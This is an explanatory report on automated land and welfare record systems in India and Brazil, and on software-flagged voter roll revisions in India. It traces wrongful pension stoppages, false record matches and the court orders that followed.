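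By August 2026 the drones had mapped 330,000 villages, according to *SVAMITVA Scheme Maps 3.30 Lakh Villages; Rs 1,713 Cr Loans Disbursed* (2026). Banks had made 11,147 loans based on the cards, or about one for every 30 villages mapped. The average loan was about 1.5 million rupees, a large sum for a village household, so the borrowers were probably not the poorest residents. Lending has been slow to follow titling, as it was in Buenos Aires. The programme also covers only land inside the settlement, so Basingh Munda could receive an accurate card for his house, but his paddy fields would stay on the register that is missing a digit.

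## Brazil's self-declared rural land register

Brazil had landholders fill in a new register themselves, whereas India's states copied old registers into their land databases. The Forest Code of 2012, which limits how much native vegetation landholders may clear, requires everyone who holds rural land to draw its boundary on an online map in the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR, from its Portuguese initials). In the Amazon, landholders must generally keep at least 80% of a property under native vegetation as a "legal reserve". Each entry shows the property and its reserve and includes the holder's taxpayer number, so officials can compare the map with satellite images and trace illegal clearing to a person.

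The CAR accepts a drawing of a property before any official has checked it, and the neighbours have no part in the process, so somebody can register land without the people who live on it hearing about it. In Rwanda, by contrast, surveyors walked each boundary with the people on both sides, and in Mexico, villages voted on the finished map. The harm is greater because the CAR is used for more than protecting forests. Many people now treat an entry as proof of a right to the land, although by law it is not.

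### From forest map to evidence of possession

Instituto Socioambiental (2026), a Brazilian environmental and indigenous rights organisation, reports that people who seize land in the Amazon show their CAR entries to notaries, buyers and land agencies as supposed proof of lawful occupation.

Honest farmers also need a CAR entry to get agricultural credit. CONAQ, the national federation of quilombola communities (descendants of people who escaped slavery), reports in its statement *A omissão dos territórios quilombolas na ADPF 743 aprofunda a invisibilidade* (2026) that an entry is also required for public purchasing programmes and electricity supply. Companies that have agreed not to buy soy or cattle from deforested land use the CAR to identify farms. Lopes explains in *Impactos das Decisões do STF em Políticas de Governança de Terras* (2026) that the rules for giving title to occupants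 of public land have included CAR registration. Each of these requirements is reasonable, but together they make an entry look more and more like a deed.

Changes in the law also gave people a reason to claim public land, since those who registered a stretch of public forest could reasonably hope to own it one day. Furumo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Land conflicts from overlapping claims in Brazil's rural environmental registry*, point to a 2017 act that gave amnesty to people who had illegally occupied public rural land between 2005 and 2011. In June 2024, Congress was considering bills that would let illegal occupants of up to 2,500 hectares get title by self-declaration, without an on-site inspection.

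Land grabbers are probably attracted more by the chance to sell the land than to borrow. Furumo and colleagues found fewer overlapping entries in municipalities that received more agricultural credit, and they suggest that land grabbers avoid applying for loans because an application could expose them. Some land grabbers clear the forest to show possession, while others leave it standing to avoid attention until they can sell.

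### Competing claims in the Amazon

To find out how often claims overlap, Furumo and colleagues compared the boundaries of 846,420 entries in the 2021 register for the nine states of Brazil's Legal Amazon. Some overlaps do not indicate a dispute. A family may have registered the same farm twice, a buyer's entry may overlap the seller's, and the outline of a government settlement covers the individual plots within it. The researchers removed the cases they could identify, along with cancelled entries, and did not count overlaps smaller than one hectare as competing claims. The personal data that helped them spot duplicates was available only for 2019, so the 2021 figures may still include some.

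Half of the entries had at least one competing claim. The entries added up to 225 million hectares but covered only 190 million hectares of land. The difference of 35 million hectares, an area about the size of Germany, came from land registered more than once. It made up 16% of the registered total, up from about 5% in the register's first years.

Entries larger than 15 "fiscal modules", a unit whose size varies by municipality, were 4% of the total but 60% of the registered area. Each overlapped about five others on average, compared with fewer than one for small entries. Competing claims covered about a quarter of the average property whatever its size, but a single large claim can cover land that dozens of small farmers have registered. Entries on titled land had 10 to 15% fewer overlaps than those on untitled land, although small titled properties went against this pattern.

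The researchers then tested whether people clear more forest where claims overlap. If clearing had nothing to do with disputes, contested land would have only its proportional share of it:

expected clearing = total clearing × (contested area ÷ total area).

For this test, Furumo and colleagues used the 2019 register and the six states with suitable deforestation data. Contested land would have lost 525,346 hectares of forest by chance, but it lost 660,842. They describe this as 21% more deforestation than chance would give. The difference of 135,496 hectares is about 21% of the observed loss but 26% of the expected loss, so their wording somewhat understates the excess. Amazonas was the only one of the six states without significantly more deforestation in contested areas.

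Other landholders seem to avoid conflict by declaring the disputed part of their property as legal reserve. They declared 27% more reserve in contested areas than in uncontested ones. Their reserve claims overlap on 9.4 million hectares, so two ranchers can each appear to meet the 80% rule by counting the same trees.

The deforestation test does not establish whether the clearing or the competing claim came first. A dispute may push a landholder to clear forest, or cleared land near a road may attract rival claims. The test compared areas without adjusting for roads or soil, so location could account for part of the excess. Overlapping drawings also do not show who has the better claim. Furumo and colleagues recommend inspecting the land before issuing a title where claims overlap, which seems about as much as the data can support.

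### Claims on public and protected land

The overlaps in the study are between private claimants, but people also use the CAR to claim public land. The Brazilian Amazon has 56 million hectares of public forest that the government has not yet assigned to any use. Claimants have illegally registered about a quarter of it as private property. The unassigned forests accounted for 12% of Amazon deforestation in 2016 and 32% in 2020, and most of the clearing recorded in them took place inside the registered areas.

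Between 2024 and 2025, the number of entries overlapping conservation units, such as national parks, rose by 9%, while the register as a whole grew by 5%, according to a bulletin that Instituto Socioambiental cites. *Dino determina que oito estados corrijam planos contra incêndios* (Mac Cord, 2026) reports that Amapá has 2,064 high-priority entries that overlap protected areas. In Acre, 91.1% of entries overlap something else on the map, though this figure may include the slivers of overlap that Furumo and colleagues discarded.

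The CAR already had software to catch some of these cases. Automatic filters compare each entry with maps of protected public land and mark any overlapping entry as "pending" until an official reviews it. This comparison needs only fixed rules, not machine learning, and it can find an overlap only if the protected area is on the map. By early 2026, almost 14 years after the Forest Code, officials had analysed only about 10% of all entries, so a suspicious entry could stay on the register for years.

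### The order to suspend entries in bulk

The Supreme Court's intervention grew out of a September 2020 lawsuit over fires and deforestation. In March 2024 the court found persistent failures in environmental policy and ordered the federal government, among other things, to process CAR entries and link them to land ownership records. Justice Flávio Dino has overseen compliance since then.

Dino found that the federal government and the states each said the other was responsible for cancelling entries on indigenous land and in conservation units. State officials added that the national system, Sicar, let them open only one entry at a time. The federal government also argued that it could not invalidate entries on indigenous land, because a 2023 law protected the compensation rights of farmers who had been there in good faith.

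On March 2, 2026, Dino ordered several changes:

- The federal government had to notify more than 2,100 holders whose entries overlapped indigenous lands or conservation units. They had one month to correct the entries or face suspension.
- It also had to build a tool that would let states change, move and suspend faulty entries automatically and in bulk, using data from the land agency Incra and the federal tax office.
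- Within three months of the tool's arrival, states had to notify the holders of incomplete entries and suspend the entries of those who did not reply.
- States could no longer reopen validated entries for updates, except where the law already allowed it, because people had used such updates to commit fraud.

These tasks, like the existing filters, do not require machine learning. Much of the speed comes from treating a failure to respond as grounds for suspension, which the CAR would have in common with some mass checks of voter rolls.

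A shortage of staff explains why Dino wanted automation. Maranhão has two permanent employees for 367,139 pending entries. At 20 entries each per working day, they would need about 37 years to check them all. Amazonas has 11 analysts and planned to clear 50,775 entries in 24 months, or roughly nine per analyst per working day. Another 21,119 entries were awaiting replies from their holders. Acre proposed 4,000 analyses a year, although it had been completing 1,400.

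In a follow-up decision in June, Dino called automated analysis the only workable answer to a national backlog of almost 10 million entries. His argument is convincing for the backlog as a whole, but people could still examine the largest claims. Only 32,069 entries made up 60% of the registered area in the Amazon. Furumo and colleagues suggest starting with properties above about 3,000 hectares, where the number of competing claims rises steeply, though they warn that owners may keep their entries below any such threshold to avoid scrutiny.

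### Why quilombola communities objected

The 2022 census counted 1.33 million quilombolas. Brazil's constitution protects their collectively held territories, but the state has been slow to issue titles. CONAQ says that fewer than 20% of quilombola communities are in the CAR. The CAR's designers had individual private properties in mind. Sicar has a module for traditional communities, but there are no specific national standards for registering their land. Many communities also lack training and internet access. In several states, officials entered titled territories as bare outlines, without linking them to the families who live there.

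Sicar already includes Indigenous lands and conservation units, so software can detect private entries that overlap them. Most quilombola territories are missing from the register. Francisco das Chagas Sousa, an adviser to CONAQ, also fears for the territories that are registered. He expects the system to automatically suspend a community's collective entry if a land grabber holds any title or land registration, even a flawed one. Sousa called this "institutional cartographic racism".

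CONAQ argues that the requirement to mark a fixed legal reserve does not suit communities that rotate their crops through the forest, and could turn their ordinary farming into an offence. A national council of traditional peoples drafted a decree on how to register these communities' land, but by March the government had not taken it forward.

The organisations do not oppose automatic checks in principle. CONAQ wants Sicar's maps to include quilombola territories so that the system can detect and block private entries on them. Daniele Bendelac, who works for a federation of quilombola associations in Pará, expects better control of overlaps to help the communities somewhat, but not enough without specific rules. Instituto Socioambiental and other groups in the Climate Observatory network asked Dino for such rules, but had received no response as of late March.

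### One overlap, checked in two ways

In a hypothetical case, a quilombola community has farmed 1,000 hectares for generations. It has a collective entry in the CAR and applied to Incra for a title years ago but has not received one. A rancher with an old deed of doubtful origin registers 400 hectares, 300 of them inside the community's land. Dino's order does not deal specifically with quilombola land, so the result depends on how officials set up the tool.

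Suppose the software first looks for a land-registry document behind each entry. It finds the rancher's deed but nothing for the community, so it suspends the community's entry. The community loses its active registration for all 1,000 hectares because of a dispute over 300, and its families may lose access to credit and other programmes. The rancher doesn't have to do anything, but the families now have to show that the deed is invalid.

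Now suppose the land, claimants and documents are the same, but the software runs its checks in a different order, starting with a search of Incra's files for pending collective claims. It finds the community's application, leaves both entries in place, marks the 300 hectares as disputed and refers the case to an inspector. The deed still counts as evidence, but so does the testimony of people who have seen the community farming there.

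If the community, like most, had no CAR entry, the document check would not reveal a conflict. An official could validate the rancher's entry, and when the community later registered, its entry would be the new, overlapping one. Dino's limit on reopening validated entries might then make the mistake harder to correct, unless a legal exception applied.

Putting collective claims first also has a drawback, because an unfounded claim could hold up a farmer with a valid title. Marking the land as disputed is therefore safer than cancelling either entry.

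Officials have not decided which database should prevail when two disagree. Lopes reports that a group of land policy specialists proposed relying on SIGEF, Incra's system of certified parcels, because its parcels match those in the property registries, while the CAR is self-declared. This makes sense for most farms but would do little for a community that has no certified parcel. The property registries are also an unreliable check. More than 96% of the records they shared with the federal government under a 2025 agreement were incomplete, so a search for documents could also miss a genuine owner's title.

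### Appeals, deadlines and Incra's AI tool

On March 26, 2026, two states appealed against parts of the order. Mato Grosso do Sul argued that suspending and cancelling entries was the federal government's responsibility. Roraima asked for more time and for family farmers' entries not to be suspended immediately, since the farmers could lose access to rural credit.

Dino's June decision divided the work more clearly. The federal government had 60 days to notify holders of entries larger than four fiscal modules that overlapped indigenous lands or federal conservation units. The states would process pending entries that did not involve federal territories. Dino approved the plans of Mato Grosso and Pará and gave eight other states 30 days to correct theirs.

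Dino also gave the federal government 20 days to report on the quality of the reference maps of rivers, relief and land cover used in the automated analysis. The preferred scale was 1:25,000, at which a millimetre on the map represents 25 metres on the ground. With coarser maps, software could easily misplace the strip of vegetation that a landholder must keep along a stream.

CONAQ repeated its objection on July 16. It asked the court to treat quilombola territories, including those not yet titled, the same as indigenous lands and conservation units. It also called for an immediate review of private entries that overlap these territories, and for consultation with the communities before any CAR decision affecting their land.

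Incra has begun using AI for a related job, on a platform separate from the CAR. Gullino (2026), in *Ferramenta para avaliar imóveis rurais remotamente faz Incra economizar R$ 25 milhões*, reports that the platform uses AI to cross-check databases and helps staff assess rural properties remotely, which has saved 25 million reais. The saving does not show whether the remote assessments are accurate.

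## Household databases in Haryana and Telangana

The governments of Haryana and Telangana, two Indian states, use software to compare records about people. They linked databases kept by separate departments, such as death registers, vehicle registrations and electricity accounts, and built one profile for each person or family. Officials use the profiles to decide who gets a pension or subsidised food, so a wrong entry can cause an old person to lose their only regular income.

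### Haryana's Family ID

Haryana, a northern state next to Delhi, launched the Parivar Pehchan Patra, or Family ID, in 2019 and made it compulsory for all welfare claims a year later. An adult signs a declaration about the household, and a local data-entry operator records it along with each member's Aadhaar number, the biometric ID number that India issues to residents. Software uses the Aadhaar numbers to look up each member in other government databases, including those for births and deaths, land, government jobs and income tax.

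Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that officials check in person what the software can't verify. If that also fails, the state works out a family's income with "logic-based artificial intelligence". The state has not explained the term, which could mean machine learning or only a set of fixed rules.

Haryana had reasons to want a better list of poor households. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023), a government statement to the state assembly, describes a lawsuit over an earlier survey of these households. The lawsuit cited public servants and large landowners who held ration cards, which entitle poor families to cheap food, and a family that had split itself on paper to collect several cards. Family ID also saved people the trouble of applying for an old-age pension. By August 2023, 103,828 people had received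 one because the software found that they qualified.

The state asked for consent before it started one of these pensions, which gave people a chance to point out mistakes. About 10% of those it approached (18,871 people) declined because their details were wrong. Dhuli Chand, aged 102, had no such chance before he lost his pension in 2022. It stopped because Family ID listed him as dead. His family went to the district offices at least ten times. In September he rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession, with a placard announcing that he was alive. Officials restored the pension after he met a local politician.

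### Pensioners recorded as dead

Over three years, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows because its records listed them as dead. Pulitzer Center reports that several thousand of them were alive. Most of the stops may still have been correct, since many pensioners die every year. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Number Pension Beneficiaries* lists 71,873 old-age pensions stopped because of death in 2022, about 4% of the total, which is a plausible death rate for people over 60. The figure for 2019, before Family ID governed pensions, was higher, at 88,226. (The state's figures don't fully agree, because no three calendar years in this list add up to 277,115.)

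Nobody has published the true error rate. From July 2021 to August 2023, the state received 7,583 requests to mark somebody as alive, equal to about 2% of the 329,594 pension stoppages. This is only a rough guide because the two counts may cover different periods, some requests may have come from people without pensions, and pensioners who never learned why their money had stopped would not have known to ask.

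Haryana stopped 63,353 old-age pensions because of data families had declared in Family ID, then restored 44,050 of them, or 70%, after checking. Most of the recipients whose pensions were not restored had died. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023) also covers widows' and disability pensions, and reports that officials had restored 67,614 of 104,655 stopped pensions by February 2023. Just over half of these restorations were in one district, Yamunanagar, which suggests a single large mistake there. Elsewhere, officials restored about half of the pensions they had stopped. These rates should not be applied to all the pensions stopped for death, because the state says it took those deaths from the national death register.

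In a statement, the government explained one way a living person ends up listed as dead. Anyone who registers a death must enter the dead person's Aadhaar number, but some people entered their own. Family ID's software looked up that number and automatically marked its owner as dead. This takes only a fixed rule that relies entirely on one number, not machine learning. Comparing the name on the death certificate with the name in Family ID would probably have caught many of these cases.

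The Tribune's *Pension predicament* describes a case that may have started this way. Mahavir Singh, 73, learned in July 2025 that Family ID listed both him and his wife as dead, though only she had died, in 2024. An official gave a different explanation, that Singh's Aadhaar details were out of date in the system.

Income entries could be just as wrong. Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension when Family ID showed her and her nine-year-old granddaughter each earning 600,000 rupees a year. The district office told her son to get an income certificate, but he had to show the Family ID to apply for one.

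### Ram Chander's correction

Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, live in the village of Chhichhrana. In March 2022 they found out that their pensions, which had begun six months earlier, had stopped because Family ID listed them as dead. Chander complained to several offices. In May he submitted a notarised statement that he and his wife were alive.

Family ID showed them as alive by July, but another government database did not. Officials at the district office told Chander they had corrected the mistake. He then went to the local data-entry operator, found his status was still "dead", and returned to the district office. "This kept happening every time," he said.

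The operator could see the wrong entry and had the man in front of him, but could only submit a request to mark the man as alive. The additional deputy commissioner, who runs Family ID in the district, had to approve the request, and the couple had to go to that office in person. Their pensions restarted about six months after they had stopped.

Haryana had some reason not to let operators change entries alone, because it had caught field operators misusing the function for adding family members and was taking the cases to the police. But the software could mark a person as dead without anybody visiting the house, while reversing that required a physical check by the district office.

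### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Haryana usually links records by Aadhaar number. Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, also has to link them by names and addresses, which departments spell and abbreviate differently. Posidex Technologies developed it for the Hyderabad police in 2016, and the state began testing it on food rations the same year. The system searches up to 30 databases for anything that disqualifies a family, such as a car, a shop or a government job.

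Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) follows Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. Samagra Vedika wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and in 2021 officials rejected the family's application to renew its ration card. The card would have let them buy rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40.

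Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but Bee says none came to her house. With help from a local charity, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials then accepted that the match was false but still refused the card, saying the family earned too much. Pulitzer Center reports that this was not true. She was still waiting in January 2024.

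Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, since the state did not use it for rations before 2016. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cards it had cancelled under 2016 central government directives. According to the petition, cardholders had received no hearing. The judges said that the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute.

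By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for a fresh check and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The state had previously said that its software linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The two rates measure different things. The 7.5% covers only people who applied, and most cancelled cardholders did not. It also counts a family like Bee's as correctly cancelled if officials drop the original reason but refuse the card for another.

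### How software decides that two records match

Amnesty International describes three stages in entity resolution. The software first cleans the data and sorts similar records into groups, a step called blocking. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Next, the software scores how alike two records within a group are. Finally, it clusters the records that appear to belong to one person.

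Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, published the classic method for the scoring stage in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field, such as name or year of birth:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people and clerks make mistakes.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when the records belong to two strangers.

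Each field that agrees adds this amount to the score:

log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

Each field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The total is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. If the total passes a chosen threshold, the software classifies the records as a match.

Suppose a name agrees in 90% of true matches and in 1% of comparisons between strangers. Then *m* ÷ *u* is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90, and agreement adds 6.5 bits. In a community where the name is common, strangers might share it 10% of the time. The ratio is then 9, and agreement should add only 3.2 bits.

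Suppose that the year of birth also agrees, which adds 5.5 bits (*m* = 0.9, *u* = 0.02), and that the threshold is 10 bits. The pair with the rare name scores 12.0 and counts as a match. The pair with the common name should score 8.7 and fall short, but software that uses the 1% figure for everybody gives it 12.0 too and counts it as a match. Two strangers in the second community will agree on name and birth year once in 500 comparisons, against once in 5,000 for the rare name, so the same threshold produces ten times as many false matches there.

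The usual remedy is to estimate *u* separately for each name. The software then needs more evidence, such as a matching phone number, before it joins the records of people with common names. It will also miss more true matches among them, so a few car owners may keep their ration cards. A second weakness is that the method adds up the scores as if the fields were independent. Two brothers in one house share an address and a father's name, and often part of their own names, so the score counts much of the same evidence several times.

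Syed and Ali are common names among Hyderabad's Muslims, so the error in Bee's case is the kind to expect from this example. It does not prove that Samagra Vedika used one value of *u* for everybody. Telangana says the system uses machine learning, which can estimate these probabilities from data or replace the formula, but either kind of system still needs a threshold.

### What Amnesty could not inspect

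Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to test the software. A full audit would have needed Samagra Vedika's data, documentation and code, none of which was available. The researchers instead planned to feed invented records into EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika runs, and see which ones it joined. This test would have been imperfect because the state's version is different. They gave up because access cost too much.

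Amnesty could therefore explain the technique and the likely sources of error, but it couldn't measure how often the system was wrong or whether it made more mistakes about some groups. It did learn from a state presentation to the World Bank that the system appears to compare name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. The presentation began with the money saved and mentioned wrongful accusations only much later. Amnesty argues that a government that must justify the cost of such software has a reason to set the threshold low, since a lower threshold finds more supposed fraud. The worry is reasonable, but Amnesty had no evidence of the threshold Telangana chose.

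Telangana refused journalists' requests for the source code, saying the company had "rights over" it. India's right to information law allows an authority to release trade secrets if the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty found that the state had not considered this. Haryana also did not answer requests for information about the design of Family ID, even though it says its own staff built the system without a vendor.

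### The case against local discretion

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, defended Samagra Vedika by telling the journalists that the in-person verification it replaced was "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". He also said that several departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but the state has not published data that would let others check this.

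The complaint about the old system is believable. Village officials in Telangana had helped to record land that did not exist, and Haryana's chief minister, Nayab Singh Saini, has described pensions being paid to dead people. In Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026), he recalls that when the state moved pensions to bank accounts in 2011, 1,598,126 people in 16 districts were on the list but only 1,144,098 accounts were opened. He concluded that nearly 500,000 recipients had been fake.

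Some of them may not have opened an account. Rajasthan, a large state to the south-west, made a similar switch, recorded 290,000 pensioners as dead in 2015 and 2016, and claimed savings of 6 billion rupees. Reporters from the newspaper Dainik Bhaskar then went door to door in villages across 28 of the state's 33 districts and found that most of the pensioners listed as dead were alive.

Fraud by local officials is a good reason to check their entries against other records, but a weaker reason to stop them from correcting entries that are plainly wrong. S. Q. Masood, the activist who brought the Supreme Court case, said that people with a problem could once get an answer from local officials, "but now the officials just don't know".

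### Rajasthan gives some power back

Rajasthan had the same dispute on a larger scale. Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose in Rajasthan’s Turn to ‘Cradle to Grave’* (2025) reports that the state cancelled about 1.3 million of more than nine million pensions in 2023 and 2024 because its records listed the recipients as having died or moved away. Officials said automated processes had found 95% of the deaths, but an unknown number of the 1.3 million recipients were alive and had not moved.

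Sangri Devi, who is 81 and visually impaired, lost her pension of 750 rupees a month in 2022. Her family learned why more than two years later, when an activist looked up her record on his phone and found the reason listed as "Death". Her Aadhaar card and her pension file gave different years of birth, but she was old enough to qualify under either.

Local officials could often see that an entry was wrong. Pani Devi, the elected head of a village council, said that once the state cancelled a pension, the council had "little to no power", even when the rightful pensioner stood in front of its members. A block development officer, who works one level above the villages, wrote to the state capital, Jaipur, about a woman whose record had been changed to list her as Ganga Singh, male, instead of Gangadevi, female. He could not correct it himself. So many complaints reached Jaipur that the IT department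 set up another website to receive them.

At the end of 2024, after protests and press reports, a senior official gave written assurances that the state would give clearer reasons for cancelling a pension. If records did not match, it would suspend payment and cancel the pension only after field staff had checked. It might also pay up to 36 months of arrears, up from a limit of 12. A former director of the pensions department said that village and block officers could now reopen cancelled pensions and verify deaths in the village assembly. These changes bring back local verifiers without returning to cash and paper lists, but some pensioners the reporter met in 2025 were still waiting.

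Rajasthan also planned to automate more. In January 2025 it invited seven companies, including IBM India, Accenture and Deloitte, to bid for a five-year contract to build a machine-learning system called SMART. The system would combine data from 117 departments into "golden records", help decide who is eligible and remove those who are not. Although the state had been using its databases to stop pensions, an IT official said that it did not yet trust them enough to start pensions automatically.

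### Corrections and court cases since 2025

In February 2026 Saini told Haryana's assembly that officials had found discrepancies in about 130,000 pension cases but would keep paying while they checked. That is better than what happened to Chander, whose payments stopped before officials checked. But the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026) reported in June that pensioners had 30 days to get their date of birth verified in Family ID or lose the money.

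Many older Indians have no birth certificate. Punjab Kesari reports that in July the state agreed to accept a son's or daughter's papers as evidence of age for people without the listed documents. It also reports that in November the state gave the final decision on birth dates to sub-divisional and district officers, who work well above the village level.

Haryana also returned to visiting homes. Punjab Kesari reports that inspectors will go door to door to recheck about 400,000 cancelled ration cards. State records have continued to list living people as dead. Punjab Kesari reports that Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old man in Faridabad, lost his pension because the records say he died on March 26, 2025.

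Courts have mostly dealt with individual corrections and left the databases in place. Haryana's government says the Punjab and Haryana High Court dismissed two challenges to Family ID. In a case before the Punjab and Haryana High Court (2024), a man who had asked the district office in December 2022 to add a relative to his Family ID was still waiting in April 2024. His lawyer said he would be satisfied if the court just told the officer to decide. The state's human rights commission was more forceful in one case. It demanded that officials reactivate an elderly Panipat man's Family ID, which they had deactivated without telling him, according to The Tribune's *Rights panel serves notices on 7 officials*.

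In November 2023, the Telangana High Court found that Maher Bee, whose family had lost its claim to rations over a car it did not own, was eligible for a ration card and would get one when the state next issued new cards. Telangana Today's *Telangana HC takes up plea on Family Register Certificate* (2026) reports that residents can also use a family certificate based on the state's ration data to prove that they are eligible to vote, and that petitioners have asked the High Court to rule this unconstitutional.

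## Voter rolls checked by software in India and the United States

India's Election Commission is rechecking almost every voter in many states, including Telangana, where residents have used a family certificate based on ration data to prove that they are eligible to vote. The recheck, called the Special Intensive Revision, compares today's voters with rolls from the early 2000s. Some American states run a narrower check, using federal databases to look for non-citizens. In both countries, central software matches the records, and a voter it flags may have to produce documents to stay on the roll.

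### How India used to revise its rolls

India carried out its last intensive revision between 2002 and 2004. *India's SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action* (Gupta, 2026) describes how enumerators went door to door and filled in the record themselves. Voters did not have to return a form by a deadline, and the guidelines told officials that "it is not the job of the enumerator to determine citizenship".

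This approach followed an earlier purge. In 1992 the Commission told its officers that voters had to prove their citizenship. One officer in Delhi then treated all 18,000 residents of a slum colony as possible foreigners, and over 16,000 of them could no longer vote. A 1995 Supreme Court ruling, *Lal Babu Hussein*, ended the practice. Officials must now presume that a listed voter was properly registered, and must explain their suspicion and hear the voter's reply before removing anyone.

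The old system also had failings. Political parties could manipulate the rolls to some extent, and a 2018 study in Karnataka found that Muslims were missing from them at markedly higher rates than other people. After 2004 the Commission made only lighter revisions, which left many voters who had died or moved away on the rolls.

### The Special Intensive Revision

The Commission began the new revision in June 2025 in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India that many people leave to find work. Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling station, delivered forms preprinted with each voter's details. Voters who were not on the 2003 roll also had to supply one of 11 documents. The Commission omitted anyone who did not return the form from the draft roll. Brazil's order to suspend land entries in bulk also penalizes holders who do not respond.

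Bihar's draft roll left out about 6.5 million of 78.9 million voters. The Commission listed 2.2 million as dead, 3.6 million as moved or not found, and 700,000 as registered in more than one place. The Supreme Court ordered the Commission to publish the omitted names with reasons and to accept Aadhaar cards as proof of identity. The final roll had 74.2 million names.

The Commission extended the revision to 12 more states and territories in October 2025 and to another 19 in May 2026. More than 130 million names had been dropped by October 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*. Gupta describes these as omissions from draft rolls, which people can still contest. Many of the names belonged to voters who had died, moved or registered twice, so the total does not show how many people wrongly lost their vote.

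In West Bengal, Bihar's neighbour, officials left 5.82 million people off the draft roll, including 2.42 million they recorded as dead, 1.99 million as moved, 1.22 million as absent and 140,000 as registered elsewhere. The economist Debraj Ray (2026) estimates in *SIR and the BJP’s Bengal Majority* that about 420,000 of the state's voters die each year. At that rate, the recorded deaths would amount to less than six years of missed removals, which is believable after more than two decades without a full check.

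The "moved" and "absent" entries are less certain because they depended on what a booth-level officer concluded about a household. Supreme Court Observer reports that people in these categories could not appeal. When they objected, officers told them to apply again as new voters.

### How the software flags a voter

After Bihar, the Commission stopped asking everyone to submit documents with the form. Voters could instead link themselves or a relative to an entry on the old roll, a step called mapping. In October 2025 the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database". The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that, a few weeks before the draft rolls were due, the Commission switched on software to test whether these links were plausible.

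The software is part of ERONET, the network that registration officers use to process forms and match current voters with old entries. The Commission calls an implausible link a "logical discrepancy". Fathima and Singaravel, in *Explained*, point out that this term does not appear in election law and that officials in different states have described different lists of triggers, with up to 11 in Karnataka. ThePrint's *6 kids too many?* (2026) sets out the main rules from the Commission's statement to the Supreme Court. The software flags a link if:

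- six or more voters have linked themselves to the same person;
- the voter is less than 15 or more than 50 years younger than the parent;
- the voter is less than 40 years younger than the grandparent;
- the name on the current roll does not match the name on the old one.

These are fixed rules, not machine learning. But the Commission has not explained how it converted the old rolls into text or how it compares names, and either step could use machine learning.

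A mistake on the old roll can trigger a flag even if everything the voter wrote is true. Suppose the 2002 roll lists a man as 30 years old. The software calculates his age in 2025 as 53. If his daughter is 40, the calculated gap is 13 years, and the software flags her. If the enumerator guessed wrong in 2002 and he was really 35, the true gap is 18 years and there is nothing to investigate.

The Commission had reason to look for false links. It found 8,682 people whom more than ten voters each had claimed as a parent, and seven people with more than 100 supposed children each. But a rule that starts at six children also flags ordinary large families. When the Commission defended the 15-year rule by citing the legal age of marriage, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether India was a country "where there is no child marriage".

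Names caused far more flags than these extreme cases. The state broadcaster's News On AIR (2025) reported that 8.5 million West Bengal voters, 11% of the total, had a father's name that did not match. The New Indian Express' *ERONet at centre of ECI dispute over control of electoral-roll database* (2026) explains that many old rolls are in regional scripts such as Telugu, Kannada and Marathi, and that converting a name can change its spelling. A senior state election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the quality of the digitised rolls, and that they might be 95% accurate or 60%. The Wire, an Indian news site, describes how Shikha Sen lost her place on the roll, presumably because her school-leaving certificate called her Shikha Dasgupta. Anyone familiar with local naming customs could have resolved this quickly.

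In Bihar, the Commission had recently abandoned a similar method, which used software to find duplicate voters. It told the Supreme Court that the results were unreliable and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

In mid-December 2025, the new software's lists of flagged voters included 13.1 million people in West Bengal (17% of the electorate) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41%). West Bengal's number fell to 9.5 million by early January, and the Commission did not explain how it had cleared the other 3.6 million. In at least one state, it kept changing the software during the revision. According to Outlook India's *SIR And ERONET* (2026), another 17.6 million voters in Telangana, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Delhi had received notices about discrepancies by September 2026.

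### Who could dismiss a flag

The Commission's main defence is that the software removes nobody. It told the Supreme Court that a discrepancy "merely leads to issuance of notice for the purpose of verification". The voter can then explain the mismatch or bring documents, and a local electoral registration officer makes the decision. That is correct by law, and the system would have been much less troubling if officers had used their own judgement on each flag.

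But the Commission gave the officers no written standard for what evidence would clear a voter, and district officers in West Bengal asked for one at a meeting in early 2026. Instructions often reached officers through WhatsApp groups and video calls, sometimes after the software had changed. The Reporters' Collective concluded that the legally responsible officials had become either "rubber stamps" or powerless intermediaries.

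In September 2026, Maharashtra's chief electoral officer asked the Commission to change the software so that registration officers could decide on discrepancies themselves, and could excuse a voter from a hearing if the documents were satisfactory. An official quoted in The New Indian Express' *Maharashtra CEO writes to EC seeking more powers for EROs* (2026) said that the notices came from the central system and that the Commission had accepted the request.

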